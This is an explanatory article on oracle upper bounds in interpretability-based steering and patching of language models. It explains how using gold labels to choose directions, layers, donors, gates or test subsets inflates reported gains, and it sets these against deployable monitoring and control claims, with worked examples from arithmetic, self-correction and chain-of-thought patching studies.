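# Oracle Upper Bounds and Deployable Claims in Interpretability-Based Control of Language Models

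## What an oracle upper bound is

Interpretability research tries to explain what a language model does by looking at its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a question and producing an answer. Some researchers also change those numbers while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. These experiments often report large gains in accuracy, but many of the gains depend on information that nobody has when a model is in use, most often the correct answer to the question being tested. The score of a method that uses such information is called an oracle upper bound, and researchers treat it as a ceiling for methods that don't use that information.

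*Vanilla Steering for LLM Arithmetic*, an undated project page, reports an experiment on addition that used both kinds of method. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model that gets about 87 per cent of five-digit sums wrong. The researcher trained a classifier on the model's activations at the equals sign, and it perfectly separated the sums the model would get right from those it would get wrong (an AUROC of 1.0, where 0.5 is chance). However, pushing the activations along a direction that leads from failures to successes flipped at most 5.8 per cent of answers, or 9.8 per cent with an adaptive strength, which the researcher labels an upper bound. Every sum came out right when the researcher instead pushed the activations toward the correct digit at each step of the answer, but that method requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

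### Layers, probes, steering and patching

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of 896 numbers in the model above and several thousand in larger ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, describe each layer as two blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving out some rescaling,

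$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \mathrm{Attn}(x^{l}) + \mathrm{FFN}\big(x^{l} + \mathrm{Attn}(x^{l})\big),$$

where $x^{l}$ is the vector on entry to layer $l$. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model compares the vector with a table that has one row for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score, its logit. The token with the highest logit is the likeliest to come next.

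A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from a model's activations. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) used probes on questions with an unstated constraint. Their opening example asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most of the leading models said to walk, although the car has to be there. In the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, a linear probe distinguished questions with such a constraint from matched questions without one 94.5 per cent of the time. The activations therefore contained this information, but a probe alone cannot show whether the model uses it.

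Because the blocks of a transformer communicate by addition, an experimenter can join in with an addition of their own. This is activation steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the activation at some layer and position, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to compute $v$. A common one takes the average activation over examples that show a behaviour, such as answering with many emoji, and subtracts the average activation over examples that do not.

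In the addition experiment the successful $v$ was $W_c$, the row of the output table that belongs to the correct digit $c$. Adding $\alpha W_c$ just before the output raises the logit of any digit $d$ by about $\alpha\, W_c \cdot W_d$, and the rise is largest for $c$ itself. If the model was about to write a wrong digit $w$, the smallest strength that overturns it is roughly

$$\alpha_{\min} = \frac{\mathrm{logit}_w - \mathrm{logit}_c}{\lVert W_c \rVert^2 - W_c \cdot W_w}.$$

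The median strength needed was between 28 and 34, and a strength of 100 was enough for every sum. The formula does not depend on whether the model has made a sensible start on the sum, and a large enough push produces the right digit either way. The 100 per cent result is therefore weak evidence about the model's arithmetic. *How Would You Do Math If You Only Had Matrices?*, a draft article on a similar project, makes the same distinction between getting a model to emit a known answer and getting it to compute one.

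Activation patching replaces an activation instead of adding to it. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" (the donor run) and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that activation has something to do with the landmark. Patching from a run that works into one that fails tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching the other way tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ when a behaviour needs two components at once, because damaging either one breaks the behaviour but restoring only one does not bring it back.

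### What makes information privileged

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its gold label (the correct or target answer in the dataset) and $\theta$ for everything the designer fixed beforehand, such as steering vectors, probe weights, layers and thresholds. An intervention $a$ specifies what to change, where and by how much; doing nothing also counts. A deployable method chooses it by a rule

$$a = \pi(x;\theta),$$

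and an oracle method by a rule

$$a = \pi(x, y;\theta).$$

The model's own activations on $x$ count as part of $x$, since anyone who can run the model can read them. Privileged information includes $y$ and anything else that would be missing when a new input arrives, such as a record of whether the model went on to answer correctly.

A deployable method can learn from labelled data, as a spam filter does, but it cannot use the labels of the inputs it is evaluated on. Almost every useful $\theta$ comes from labelled data. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026), whose "gold-aware" methods are oracle methods in this sense, keeps training and test labels separate by splitting the data for each behaviour: 700 labelled examples to build the steering vectors, 200 to train predictors and choose fixed settings, and 100 for the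 test. Every part of $\theta$ must be chosen without the test labels. If a rule's designer picked the layer by its results on the test inputs, the rule is not deployable as scored, even if it uses only $x$ when it runs.

The definition also shows when an oracle score is a ceiling. Let $A$ be the set of permitted interventions and $s(a;x,y)$ the score of one of them. Then

$$\max_{a \in A} s(a;x,y) \;\ge\; s\big(\pi(x;\theta);x,y\big)$$

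for every method that chooses from $A$. A method with other interventions at its disposal may do better, and so may any method if the oracle did not in fact take the maximum. Nelwan and Wicaksono have a case of the latter. For one behaviour in a Llama model, they used the gold answer to rank layers one at a time and steered the best three, which raised the probability of the target answer by 24.5 percentage points. A method that read no test labels gained 25.3. Trying all 4,960 sets of three layers on each input, and keeping the best by the gold answer, gained 26.2. Only the last of these figures is a ceiling.

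The term "privileged" comes from earlier machine-learning research. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, imagined a teacher who supplies explanations and comments along with the training examples, and renamed this "hidden information" privileged. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of predicting, before an operation, how a patient will be three weeks after it. The files of past patients also record complications during surgery and symptoms in the following weeks. Training uses triplets $(x, x^*, y)$, where $x^*$ is this extra information, but the trained rule takes only $x$ as input, so it is deployable by the definition above. An interpretability oracle differs in that it still has the extra information at test time.

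The "oracle" in "activation oracle" means something one consults, and has no connection with upper bounds. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that takes in another model's activations and a plain-English question about them, then outputs a written answer. It needs no gold label to run, and its answers can be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) is about how far to trust those answers.

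### Where privileged information enters

In machine learning, the accidental version of this problem is called leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reports of it from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. In one case, a model predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. Interpretability researchers often include such information on purpose and disclose it. Either way, a reader has to find where the information entered the experiment, and there are six places to look.

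The steering direction may be derived from the answer, as $W_c$ was. Averaging the direction over training examples avoids this, because the same vector is then used for every new input.

Patching requires choosing a donor to take activations from. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can't They Remember?*, studied audio models that lose track of a background sound, such as rain, during a conversation. For questions the model had failed, they patched in activations from other conversations with the same sound where it had answered correctly. This raised accuracy in the longest conversations from 0.13 to 0.75. Finding such a donor requires the gold label, which here is the sound itself, and a record of which trials succeeded.

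The choice of layer and strength is easier to overlook. Ye and colleagues try a grid of layers and strengths for each way of building a vector and report the best score, which they call its "steering potential". The name is fair, and the score is a fair way to compare methods of building vectors, but a user would have to choose one setting in advance, and the best of many scores on the same inputs is partly luck. Nelwan and Wicaksono's oracle methods go further and use the gold answer to choose the layers separately for each input.

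A method must also decide whether to intervene at all, because steering can make a correct answer wrong. A gate that steers only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong avoids this, but it needs gold labels to identify those questions. Nelwan and Wicaksono's deployable method uses a gate that relies on a predicted answer instead.

The choice of inputs to score also matters. Xiao and colleagues patched only trials from the failed set, where accuracy was already close to the bottom, so there were few correct answers to lose. Nelwan and Wicaksono give some results only for "movable" inputs, those where the unsteered model gave the gold answer a probability below 0.99, and report the full test set as well. Both choices make sense for measuring how much room for improvement exists, but a user cannot sort incoming questions this way without knowing the correct answers.

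Some methods also need activations from a clean reference run. Li and colleagues took theirs from a version of each question that states the catch outright, but anyone able to write that version could give it to the model directly. For GPT-OSS-20B, one of their two open-weight models, this would also have worked better. Stating the catch raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points over neutral filler of the same length, while patching barely changed the answer. Similarly, anyone with a second model that already answers correctly could use its answers instead of borrowing its activations.

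### Mechanism, monitoring and control claims

None of this makes an oracle experiment a bad one. It depends on the claim.

A mechanism claim concerns what a model represents, or how an internal change affects its output. Using gold labels does not weaken such a claim and often helps test it, because they let the experimenter construct a sharp contrast. The evidence must, however, be specific to the claimed mechanism. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes four properties that are easily confused: "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". A probe may find a variable that the model ignores. An attribution method may single out a component that matters for fluent text in general, and changing an activation may change the answer whatever that activation represents. A mechanism claim therefore depends heavily on its controls. When Xiao and colleagues used donors with a different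 sound, accuracy reached only 0.17, which rules out that any disturbance would have helped. They present their interventions as a diagnosis, not as "deployable mitigation methods".

A monitoring claim is that a score computed from $x$ and $\theta$ identifies cases of interest, such as wrong answers or policy violations. Gold labels may be used to evaluate the monitor afterwards, but not to run it. The monitor has to work on new cases, in roughly the mix found in use, with a threshold fixed in advance. It should also add information that was not already visible. In *ObserverBench*, a framework for testing internal estimates by the decisions they lead to, Erramilli (2026) warns of probes that merely repeat information from the prompt or the output. The addition probe, with its AUROC of 1.0, is at least a candidate for such a monitor.

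A control claim has the strictest requirements. The method has to choose its intervention without privileged information and improve outcomes overall, after subtracting the answers it spoils and any damage to the rest of the text. Good monitoring does not guarantee this. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering seven models, at six strengths each, along directions that probes had found for hallucination (confident false statements) did not correct a single hallucinated answer. The directions may accompany hallucination without causing it, or the steering may have been too crude; the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Control can also fail when the intervention works. In one of Erramilli's tasks, a monitor separated permitted from forbidden requests perfectly, but the budget allowed intervention on only some of them. Because the monitor ignored how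 much harm each violation would do, it allocated the interventions poorly.

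## How selection with the correct answers inflates a gain

An experimenter who knows the correct answers can raise a score without improving the intervention. In simple cases, the inflation is easy to calculate.

### Choosing among candidates

Suppose an experimenter tries $n$ interventions on each question and uses the gold label to keep one that gives the right answer, if there is one. If every intervention succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so gold selection succeeds with probability

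$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $n = 10$, that is 89 per cent. Choosing one of the ten at random would give 20 per cent. The inflation is worse for yes/no questions, where one intervention that makes the model answer yes and another that makes it answer no are enough to score 100 per cent, even on questions the model knows nothing about.

The formula can be far off when some questions are harder than others. If $p$ is 0.4 on half the questions and zero on the rest, the average is still 0.2, but ten tries succeed on only about 50 per cent of questions. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) report that a single attempt by the small model GPT-5.4 nano fixed 67.0 per cent of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. If the bugs were equally hard and the attempts independent, at least one of eight attempts would succeed on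 more than 99.9 per cent of them. The actual figure was 79.0 per cent, so the model must have had almost no chance on many of the remaining bugs.

Picking the correct fix among the eight takes hidden tests that a user would not have. A selector that compared the fixes without those tests reached 76.4 per cent, a recovery of 78 per cent. Recovery also depended on the information given to the selector. For a fixed set of attempts by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, adding information from the code repository raised recovery from 24 to 40 per cent. The oracle score was the same both times, so it did not show how much of the gain a selector could recover without the hidden tests.

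Extra candidates also help less when the selector makes mistakes. If a checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and $p = 0.2$, a candidate is right and accepted with probability 0.18, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.08. Only 69 per cent of accepted answers are therefore right. A method that submits the first accepted answer cannot exceed that accuracy however many candidates it draws, and with ten it reaches 66 per cent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the general pattern that an imperfect checker does almost as well as a perfect one when there are few candidates, provided it rarely accepts wrong answers, but that its errors limit accuracy when there are many.

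Part of an oracle's lead may be luck. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained one vision-language model five times, changing only the random seed, and sampled 16 answers per problem from each version on 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as covered if at least 10 per cent of a version's answers were right. Choosing the best version for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single version did. They then shuffled the right and wrong answers to each problem among the five versions, which removes any real difference between them, and the gap was still 9.6 points on average. When they chose versions using half of the answers and scored them on the other half, the gap fell to 2.0 points.

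### Choosing when to intervene

Now suppose there is only one intervention, and the experimenter decides for each input whether to apply it. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy without it, $r$ the share of wrong answers it repairs and $h$ the share of right answers it breaks. A gate catches a share $s$ of the wrong answers (its sensitivity) and also fires on a share $f$ of the right ones (its false alarms). If the gate's mistakes are unrelated to which answers the intervention would repair or break, accuracy becomes

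$$a' = a + s\,r\,(1-a) - f\,h\,a.$$

Steering every input means $s = f = 1$, and a gold gate has $s = 1$ and $f = 0$. The realistic gate in the table has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The table shows the results for 100 inputs when steering repairs 20 per cent of wrong answers and breaks 20 per cent of right ones.

| Right without steering | Steer all | Gold gate | Realistic gate |
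|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56 | 68 | 65.2 |
| 90 | 74 | 92 | 89.8 |

In the upper row, the realistic gate recovers 65 per cent of the oracle's gain. In the lower row, the same gate does worse than leaving the model alone, because the intervention can damage ninety right answers and repair only ten wrong ones. The gold gate still shows a gain, and it could not show a loss under any intervention, because it intervenes only on wrong answers.

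The same pattern appears in real experiments. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their own answers and used the formula above for the case where every revision counts. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 of its 3,270 answers but made 159 correct ones wrong, a loss of 1.1 percentage points. A gold gate would have kept only the 122 corrections, so the same revisions would have counted as a gain of 3.7 points.

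Zhang also trained gates that use features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether to intervene. Accepting every revision lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while using the gate raised it to 86.0. On a causal reasoning test, accepting every revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, but its gate left it at 56.1. A gate should therefore be compared with both never intervening and always intervening. Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records do not establish for every model that the evaluation data was not used in tuning.

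Steering involves the same trade-off. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) describes a method that repaired wrong reasoning but damaged some correct answers. The paper adds a classifier that predicts failure from the model's activations on the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.83 on competition mathematics, and the method steers only when the classifier predicts failure. Whether such a gate helps depends on $s$ and $f$ at the chosen threshold, and on $a$, $r$ and $h$, so it cannot be determined from the AUROC alone.

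Even a perfect gate adds little accuracy if the intervention it triggers is weak. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports 88 to 91 per cent accuracy when gold labels were used to choose among 12 sampled solutions. Using the labels to request a retry exactly when the first answer was wrong added only about one point.

### Choosing the layer and the test questions

Suppose that steering has no effect at any of a model's 32 layers, and that an experimenter tests them all and reports the best. Every measured gain is then due to error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard error of 5 points (as for an accuracy near 50 per cent on 100 questions), the largest of the 32 is on average about 2.07 standard errors above zero. The best layer therefore appears to add about 10 points. Trying six strengths at each layer makes 192 settings, and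 the apparent gain rises to nearly 14 points if those errors are independent too. Using four times as many questions would halve both gains.

Actual layers are not independent, because the experimenter scores them on the same questions and neighbouring layers often have similar effects. If the errors of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.75, the 10 points would shrink to about 5. Layers also differ in their real effects. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that steering Llama-8B-Instruct at early layers did almost nothing, that layer 15 improved performance and that some other layers made it worse. When real differences are large compared with the noise, the experimenter usually picks a layer that really is good, and the inflation is small. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) shows this in a simulation of the general problem, which statisticians call the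 winner's curse. An ordinary 90 per cent confidence interval around the best candidate contained its true value less than 1 per cent of the time when there was no signal, 78 per cent of the time with a medium signal and 89 per cent with a strong one.

The inflation also depends on the number of options compared. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that its experimenters tried two layers in a Gemma model and kept the one that showed more of the resistance they were studying. If the two layers did not really differ, the higher score would exceed their shared true value by only 0.56 standard errors on average, so this choice probably did little harm. The experimenters also chose a layer for a Llama model after seeing favourable results. They acknowledge that this could bias the findings, though they fixed the layer before the main experiments. *TopoSteer*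 avoids the problem by scoring layers on the examples used to build the steering vector, without using any test outcomes.

An experimenter can also produce a gain by choosing which questions to score. In the earlier example with 60 right answers, steering every input lowers accuracy from 60 to 56 per cent. If the experimenter scores the same run only on the 40 questions the model originally got wrong, accuracy rises from 0 to 20 per cent. Both results are correct, but the second leaves out the 12 right answers that steering made wrong.

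If the model samples its answers at random, this kind of filtering also produces an apparent improvement when the intervention has no effect. A model with a 60 per cent chance of getting each question right will, on a second try without the intervention, correctly answer 60 per cent of the questions it has just failed. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives a similar example from neuroscience, in which researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment and the low-activity group then appears to respond with increased activity. The remedy is to rerun the failed questions without the intervention and compare the results. A model that always outputs its most likely token doesn't need this control, but the filtering still misses any right answers that the intervention makes wrong.

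Counting repairs and breakages separately over the whole test set solves that problem. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) reports both counts for two methods. An activation intervention fixed 40 answers and broke none, while a method acting directly on the output scores fixed 41 and broke 2. The paper also reports that, of 52 answers the activation intervention moved off the wrong option it was targeting, 14 ended up on a different wrong option, which does not change accuracy.

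### Self-correction guided by labels

Gold gating had already appeared in work on self-correction, where a model reviews its own answer and tries again. Several early studies reported large improvements in reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that these studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The loop ended as soon as an answer was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the correct answers, for up to two rounds of correction, and measured the percentage of questions answered correctly. They tested school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice common sense (CommonSenseQA) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA).

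| Model and test | First answer | Labels decide when to stop | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain turned into a loss. GPT-3.5's performance on CommonSenseQA fell sharply, largely because the model abandoned right answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking the model to find problems pushes it toward one of those options.

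Huang and colleagues also replaced the model's revised answers with random guesses. CommonSenseQA has five options, so after a wrong answer four remain, and two guesses find the right one half the time. This raises GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent, almost as high as its label-guided corrections do. For GPT-4, guessing scored higher than the model's own corrections, 91.0 against 85.5 per cent. After four rounds guessing always reaches 100 per cent, because every remaining option has been tried. Random guessing is therefore a useful baseline for any result that relies on the correct answers to decide which responses to revise. They acknowledge that the label-guided score shows what a perfect checker would make possible, and that such a checker may exist in programming, where a user can run unit tests.

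The claim in their title has not held up as a general rule. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models without labels and found improvement on average across all their benchmarks. The clearest gains came on logical formulas where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 78.6 to 92.7 per cent on these, and no model changed more than 2.1 per cent of its answers from right to wrong. On harder reasoning tests that share reached 13.25 per cent, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice puzzles. The model corrected another 12.75 per cent, so its accuracy fell by half a point overall. If labels had stopped it from revising correct answers, the same run would have shown a gain of 12.75 points. Zhang's results are also mixed. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

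### Test-domain selection and double dipping

Domain generalization means training a model on some kinds of data, such as photographs and paintings, so that it works on a kind it has never seen, such as cartoons. No examples of the new kind are therefore available for tuning the method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports that many researchers did not explain how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms under several ways of choosing settings, including an "oracle" that picks the best of 20 settings using data from the test domain.

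On average the oracle added about 2 points, but on one dataset it changed the ranking. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue. With settings chosen on the training domains, invariant risk minimization, an algorithm meant to ignore such clues, scored 51.8 per cent, and ordinary training scored 52.0. With oracle selection the scores were 70.2 and 58.5. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the oracle settings on one part of the test domain's data and scored the models on another, so luck in the choice (the winner's curse) cannot explain the difference. The selection still used privileged information, because nobody without data from the test domain had a way to find the algorithm's good settings.

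Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed oracle selection but asked researchers to label it as such and to limit access to the test domain. They also argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) reports scores with and without oracle selection, and warns that oracle selection gives algorithms with more settings more freedom to fit the test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) selects on training domains to prevent leakage, but doubts that this is the best guide to performance on other domains.

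Neuroscientists debated this problem earlier, under the name "double dipping". In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals. In 57 of them, researchers had selected data by a criterion related to the result and then measured the result on the same data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, but they showed with an example how wrong such an analysis can be. Volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select the points in the brain that responded differently between conditions, and only then split the data to train and test a classifier. The classifier identified both the type of object and the type of judgement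 more than 90 per cent of the time, and it did equally well on random numbers.

When the selection used only the training half, accuracy fell to the chance level of 50 per cent, both on the random numbers and for the type of judgement in the real data. The type of object could still be identified about 75 per cent of the time. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) estimates that more than three thousand studies over a decade suffered from a related circularity, in which researchers present what is already known as a new discovery because they do not test it against a model of existing knowledge.

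### Limits of the analogy

The random numbers in the brain-imaging example contained no information, so the decoding result was false. With a steered model that always outputs its most likely token, however, an intervention that produced a right answer will produce it again on the same question. The experimenter has shown that a successful intervention exists for that question, and lacks only a way to find it without the label. The brain-imaging example is a closer parallel when someone picks one layer for a whole test set and claims that it will help on new questions, or that the model stores some fact there. Such a claim can result from noise, but running the model on new questions to check it costs much less than a brain scan.

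Domain generalization is a poor guide to the size of the inflation because its oracle chose one setting out of 20 for an entire test domain, whereas an interpretability oracle may choose a new setting for every question. A choice among 32 layers can convey five bits of information, and specifying the answer to a five-option question takes only 2.3, so choosing a layer separately for each question can let the label determine the answer.

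In their self-correction experiments, Huang and colleagues used the label only to stop the loop, and the model wrote every new answer itself. When an experimenter builds the steering direction from the correct answer, as in the addition experiment, the label also supplies the content of the correction.

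## Steering directions built from the correct answer

In the addition experiment, steering toward the correct digit always worked because of how a transformer produces its output. *Vanilla Steering for LLM Arithmetic* is one researcher's project page about one small model, but this explanation applies much more widely.

### Why adding the correct digit always works

Qwen2.5-0.5B writes a sum one digit at a time. The researcher took the probe directions from layer 4 of the model's 24 layers. These directions captured the typical difference between sums the model gets right and sums it gets wrong. Adding such a direction once flipped at most 1.2 per cent of answers, and the stronger versions flipped less than 10 per cent. Every sum received the same direction, which might reflect something that easy sums have in common but could not specify that one sum needs an 8 in the third place and another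 needs a 2.

The output row $W_c$ of the correct digit $c$ specifies exactly that. The earlier formula for the smallest strength compared $c$ only with the wrong digit the model was about to write. In fact $c$ has to overtake every other digit $d$, so the strength must exceed

$$\alpha_{\min} = \max_{d \neq c}\; \frac{\mathrm{logit}_d - \mathrm{logit}_c}{\lVert W_c \rVert^2 - W_c \cdot W_d}.$$

The numerator is the correct digit's deficit, and the denominator is how much more the correct digit gains than its rival per unit of strength. If every denominator is positive, some strength is enough to make the correct digit win. In the project page's example, the model is about to write 1 and the right digit is 8. Pushing toward 8 also raises 7 and 9, whose rows resemble that of 8, so the hardest rival to beat may be 7 or 9 rather than 1. A strength of 50 was enough for 93 per cent of the sums.

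The formula is approximate because it omits a rescaling step just before the output. This step divides the whole vector by its size, which scales all the logits proportionally and keeps their order, but means that a longer $h$ needs a stronger push. The step also weights individual coordinates, which changes the products in the denominator.

The formula does not require $c$ to be correct. If the researcher had chosen the row for 3 every time, a large enough push would have produced a 3 every time. Choosing one row out of ten conveys about 3.3 bits, which is all the information in a digit.

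### States sorted by the answers they lead to

A direction can also contain the answer less visibly. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which usually helps on multi-step problems. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) looked for the solution in single activations from such chains. They ran each problem in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, with a chain-of-thought prompt and with a direct prompt for only the final number. They then took the residual-stream vector (the hidden state) at one token of the chain, patched it into the last position of the direct prompt at the same layer, and let the model continue.

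Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7 per cent of the problems when it had to answer directly without a patch. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried a patch for every token of the chain at every other layer, and counted a problem as recovered if any patch led to the gold answer. By that count, they recovered 99.5 per cent of the problems in Llama and 99.7 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B, including nearly all of those where the written chain ended in a wrong answer.

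A typical chain has about 170 tokens, so patching each token at each of 16 layers gives about 2,700 attempts per problem. As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took the patches that had worked on 100 problems, about 650 per problem, and replaced them with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors still produced the right answer 20.7 per cent of the time, or roughly 135 times per problem. Unless those successes fell on a small share of the problems, random vectors would also recover most problems at least once, so the 99.5 per cent is weak evidence by itself. The patch-by-patch comparison is stronger evidence, because about four in five working patches failed when replaced with random vectors.

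When a patch led Llama to write out full reasoning, the answer was right 62.5 per cent of the time, against 10.8 per cent when the patch produced a bare answer. A single fixed choice of layer and relative position, early in the chain, recovered 71 to 80 per cent of the problems if the model had enough room to write. This choice used gold labels only once for the whole test, so the labels could not convey the answer to each problem. A state from the start of a chain probably does not hold a finished answer, and more plausibly switches the model from answering at once to reasoning.

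Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used the outcomes of such patches to build steering directions. Their 9,120 questions came from 25 tasks, including logic puzzles, date calculations, sarcasm and film recommendations. For each question they generated a chain and saved the state at every token, at one late layer. They patched each state into the direct prompt and labelled it successful if the model then gave the gold answer, and failed otherwise. On average 17 per cent of the states succeeded in Llama and 28 per cent in Qwen. They averaged the successful states of the question into $c^+$ and the failed ones into $c^-$, and combined them:

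$$d = c^+ - \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^-, \qquad z' = \lVert z \rVert\, \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

Here $z$ is the last state of the direct prompt, and $z'$ replaces it once, before the model writes anything. Mehrafarin and Konstas describe this as a rotation, but the rotation is complete, so $z'$ keeps only the length of $z$. The table gives mean accuracy over the 25 tasks, in per cent.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
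|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46 | 52 |
| Chain of thought | 69 | 77 |
| Toward the successful mean $c^+$ | 80 | 82 |
| Toward the question's own direction $d$ | 85 | 86 |
| Toward the failed mean $c^-$ | 9 | 16 |
| Toward the task's average direction | 46 | 50 |

The factor of one half was the best of three values tried on the same questions, but the other two scored within about two points of it, so that choice hardly matters. The gold label matters more in an earlier step, where the method uses it to sort the states separately for every question. Building one direction in Llama takes a full chain and about 185 patched runs, each checked against the correct answer. In the final run, the model generates only 19 tokens on average, a tenth of the chain's length, but that comparison leaves out the computation needed to find the direction.

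Mehrafarin and Konstas tried two ways to steer without relying on the question's own labels. Averaging the directions of all questions in a task gave accuracy equal to or slightly below that of the direct prompt, even though each average included the questions it was tested on. They also trained a regressor (a model that predicts numbers) to predict the direction's coordinates from the direct prompt alone, and report in their limitations section that it brought no gain. Across the 25 tasks combined, recovery was therefore about zero.

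Averaged over tasks, at least one patched state produced the right answer on 96 per cent of questions in Llama and 97 per cent in Qwen. An oracle that kept one working patch per question would therefore have scored higher than the directions did, so the 85 per cent is not a strict ceiling either.

### A restored computation or a chosen answer

The increase from 46 to 85 per cent has two possible explanations. The direction may restore a computation that the direct prompt suppresses, so that the model derives the answer. Or the direction may carry the answer itself, taken from the gold label, so that the model only has to output it.

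The failed-state control does not show whether the states carried answers. The failed mean comes from the same chain and layer as the successful mean, and in Llama the two are only about 27 degrees apart, yet accuracy drops to 9 per cent with the failed mean. This rules out the possibility that any state from the chain would have worked. But the same drop would be expected if the states carried answers, because sorting them by the gold label would put the right answers into one average and the wrong ones into the other.

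On yes/no questions, a label that chooses between a push toward yes and a push toward no guarantees a perfect score, and the averages could work in the same way. Suppose half of a chain's states tip the model toward yes and half toward no, regardless of the gold answer. The labels then put all the states that favour the gold answer in $c^+$, so $d$ points toward that answer. Some of Qwen's results resemble this pattern. The table compares three two-answer tasks with two arithmetic tasks.

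| Task (Qwen 2.5 7B) | Direct | Chain | Own direction | Failed mean | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Judgement | 56 | 55 | 86 | 28 | 57 |
| StrategyQA | 69 | 74 | 92 | 29 | 68 |
| Sports Understanding | 70 | 75 | 92 | 14 | 66 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 2 | 89 | 74 | 0 | 44 |
| GSM8K | 20 | 90 | 83 | 9 | 44 |

Causal Judgement is the clearest case. About 45 per cent of the patched states succeeded on it, which is close to chance. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a probe on each task to predict whether a state would succeed, and tested it on questions it had not seen. The probe does not have the gold answer to a new question, so it can only detect qualities that successful states share across questions. Its AUROC averaged 0.80 in Qwen but was 0.52 on Causal Judgement, almost exactly chance. The directions still raised accuracy on that task by 30 points. Mehrafarin and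 Konstas suggest that the difference between the states may be hard for a linear probe to detect there, but the simpler explanation is that the gain came from the gold answers used to build the directions.

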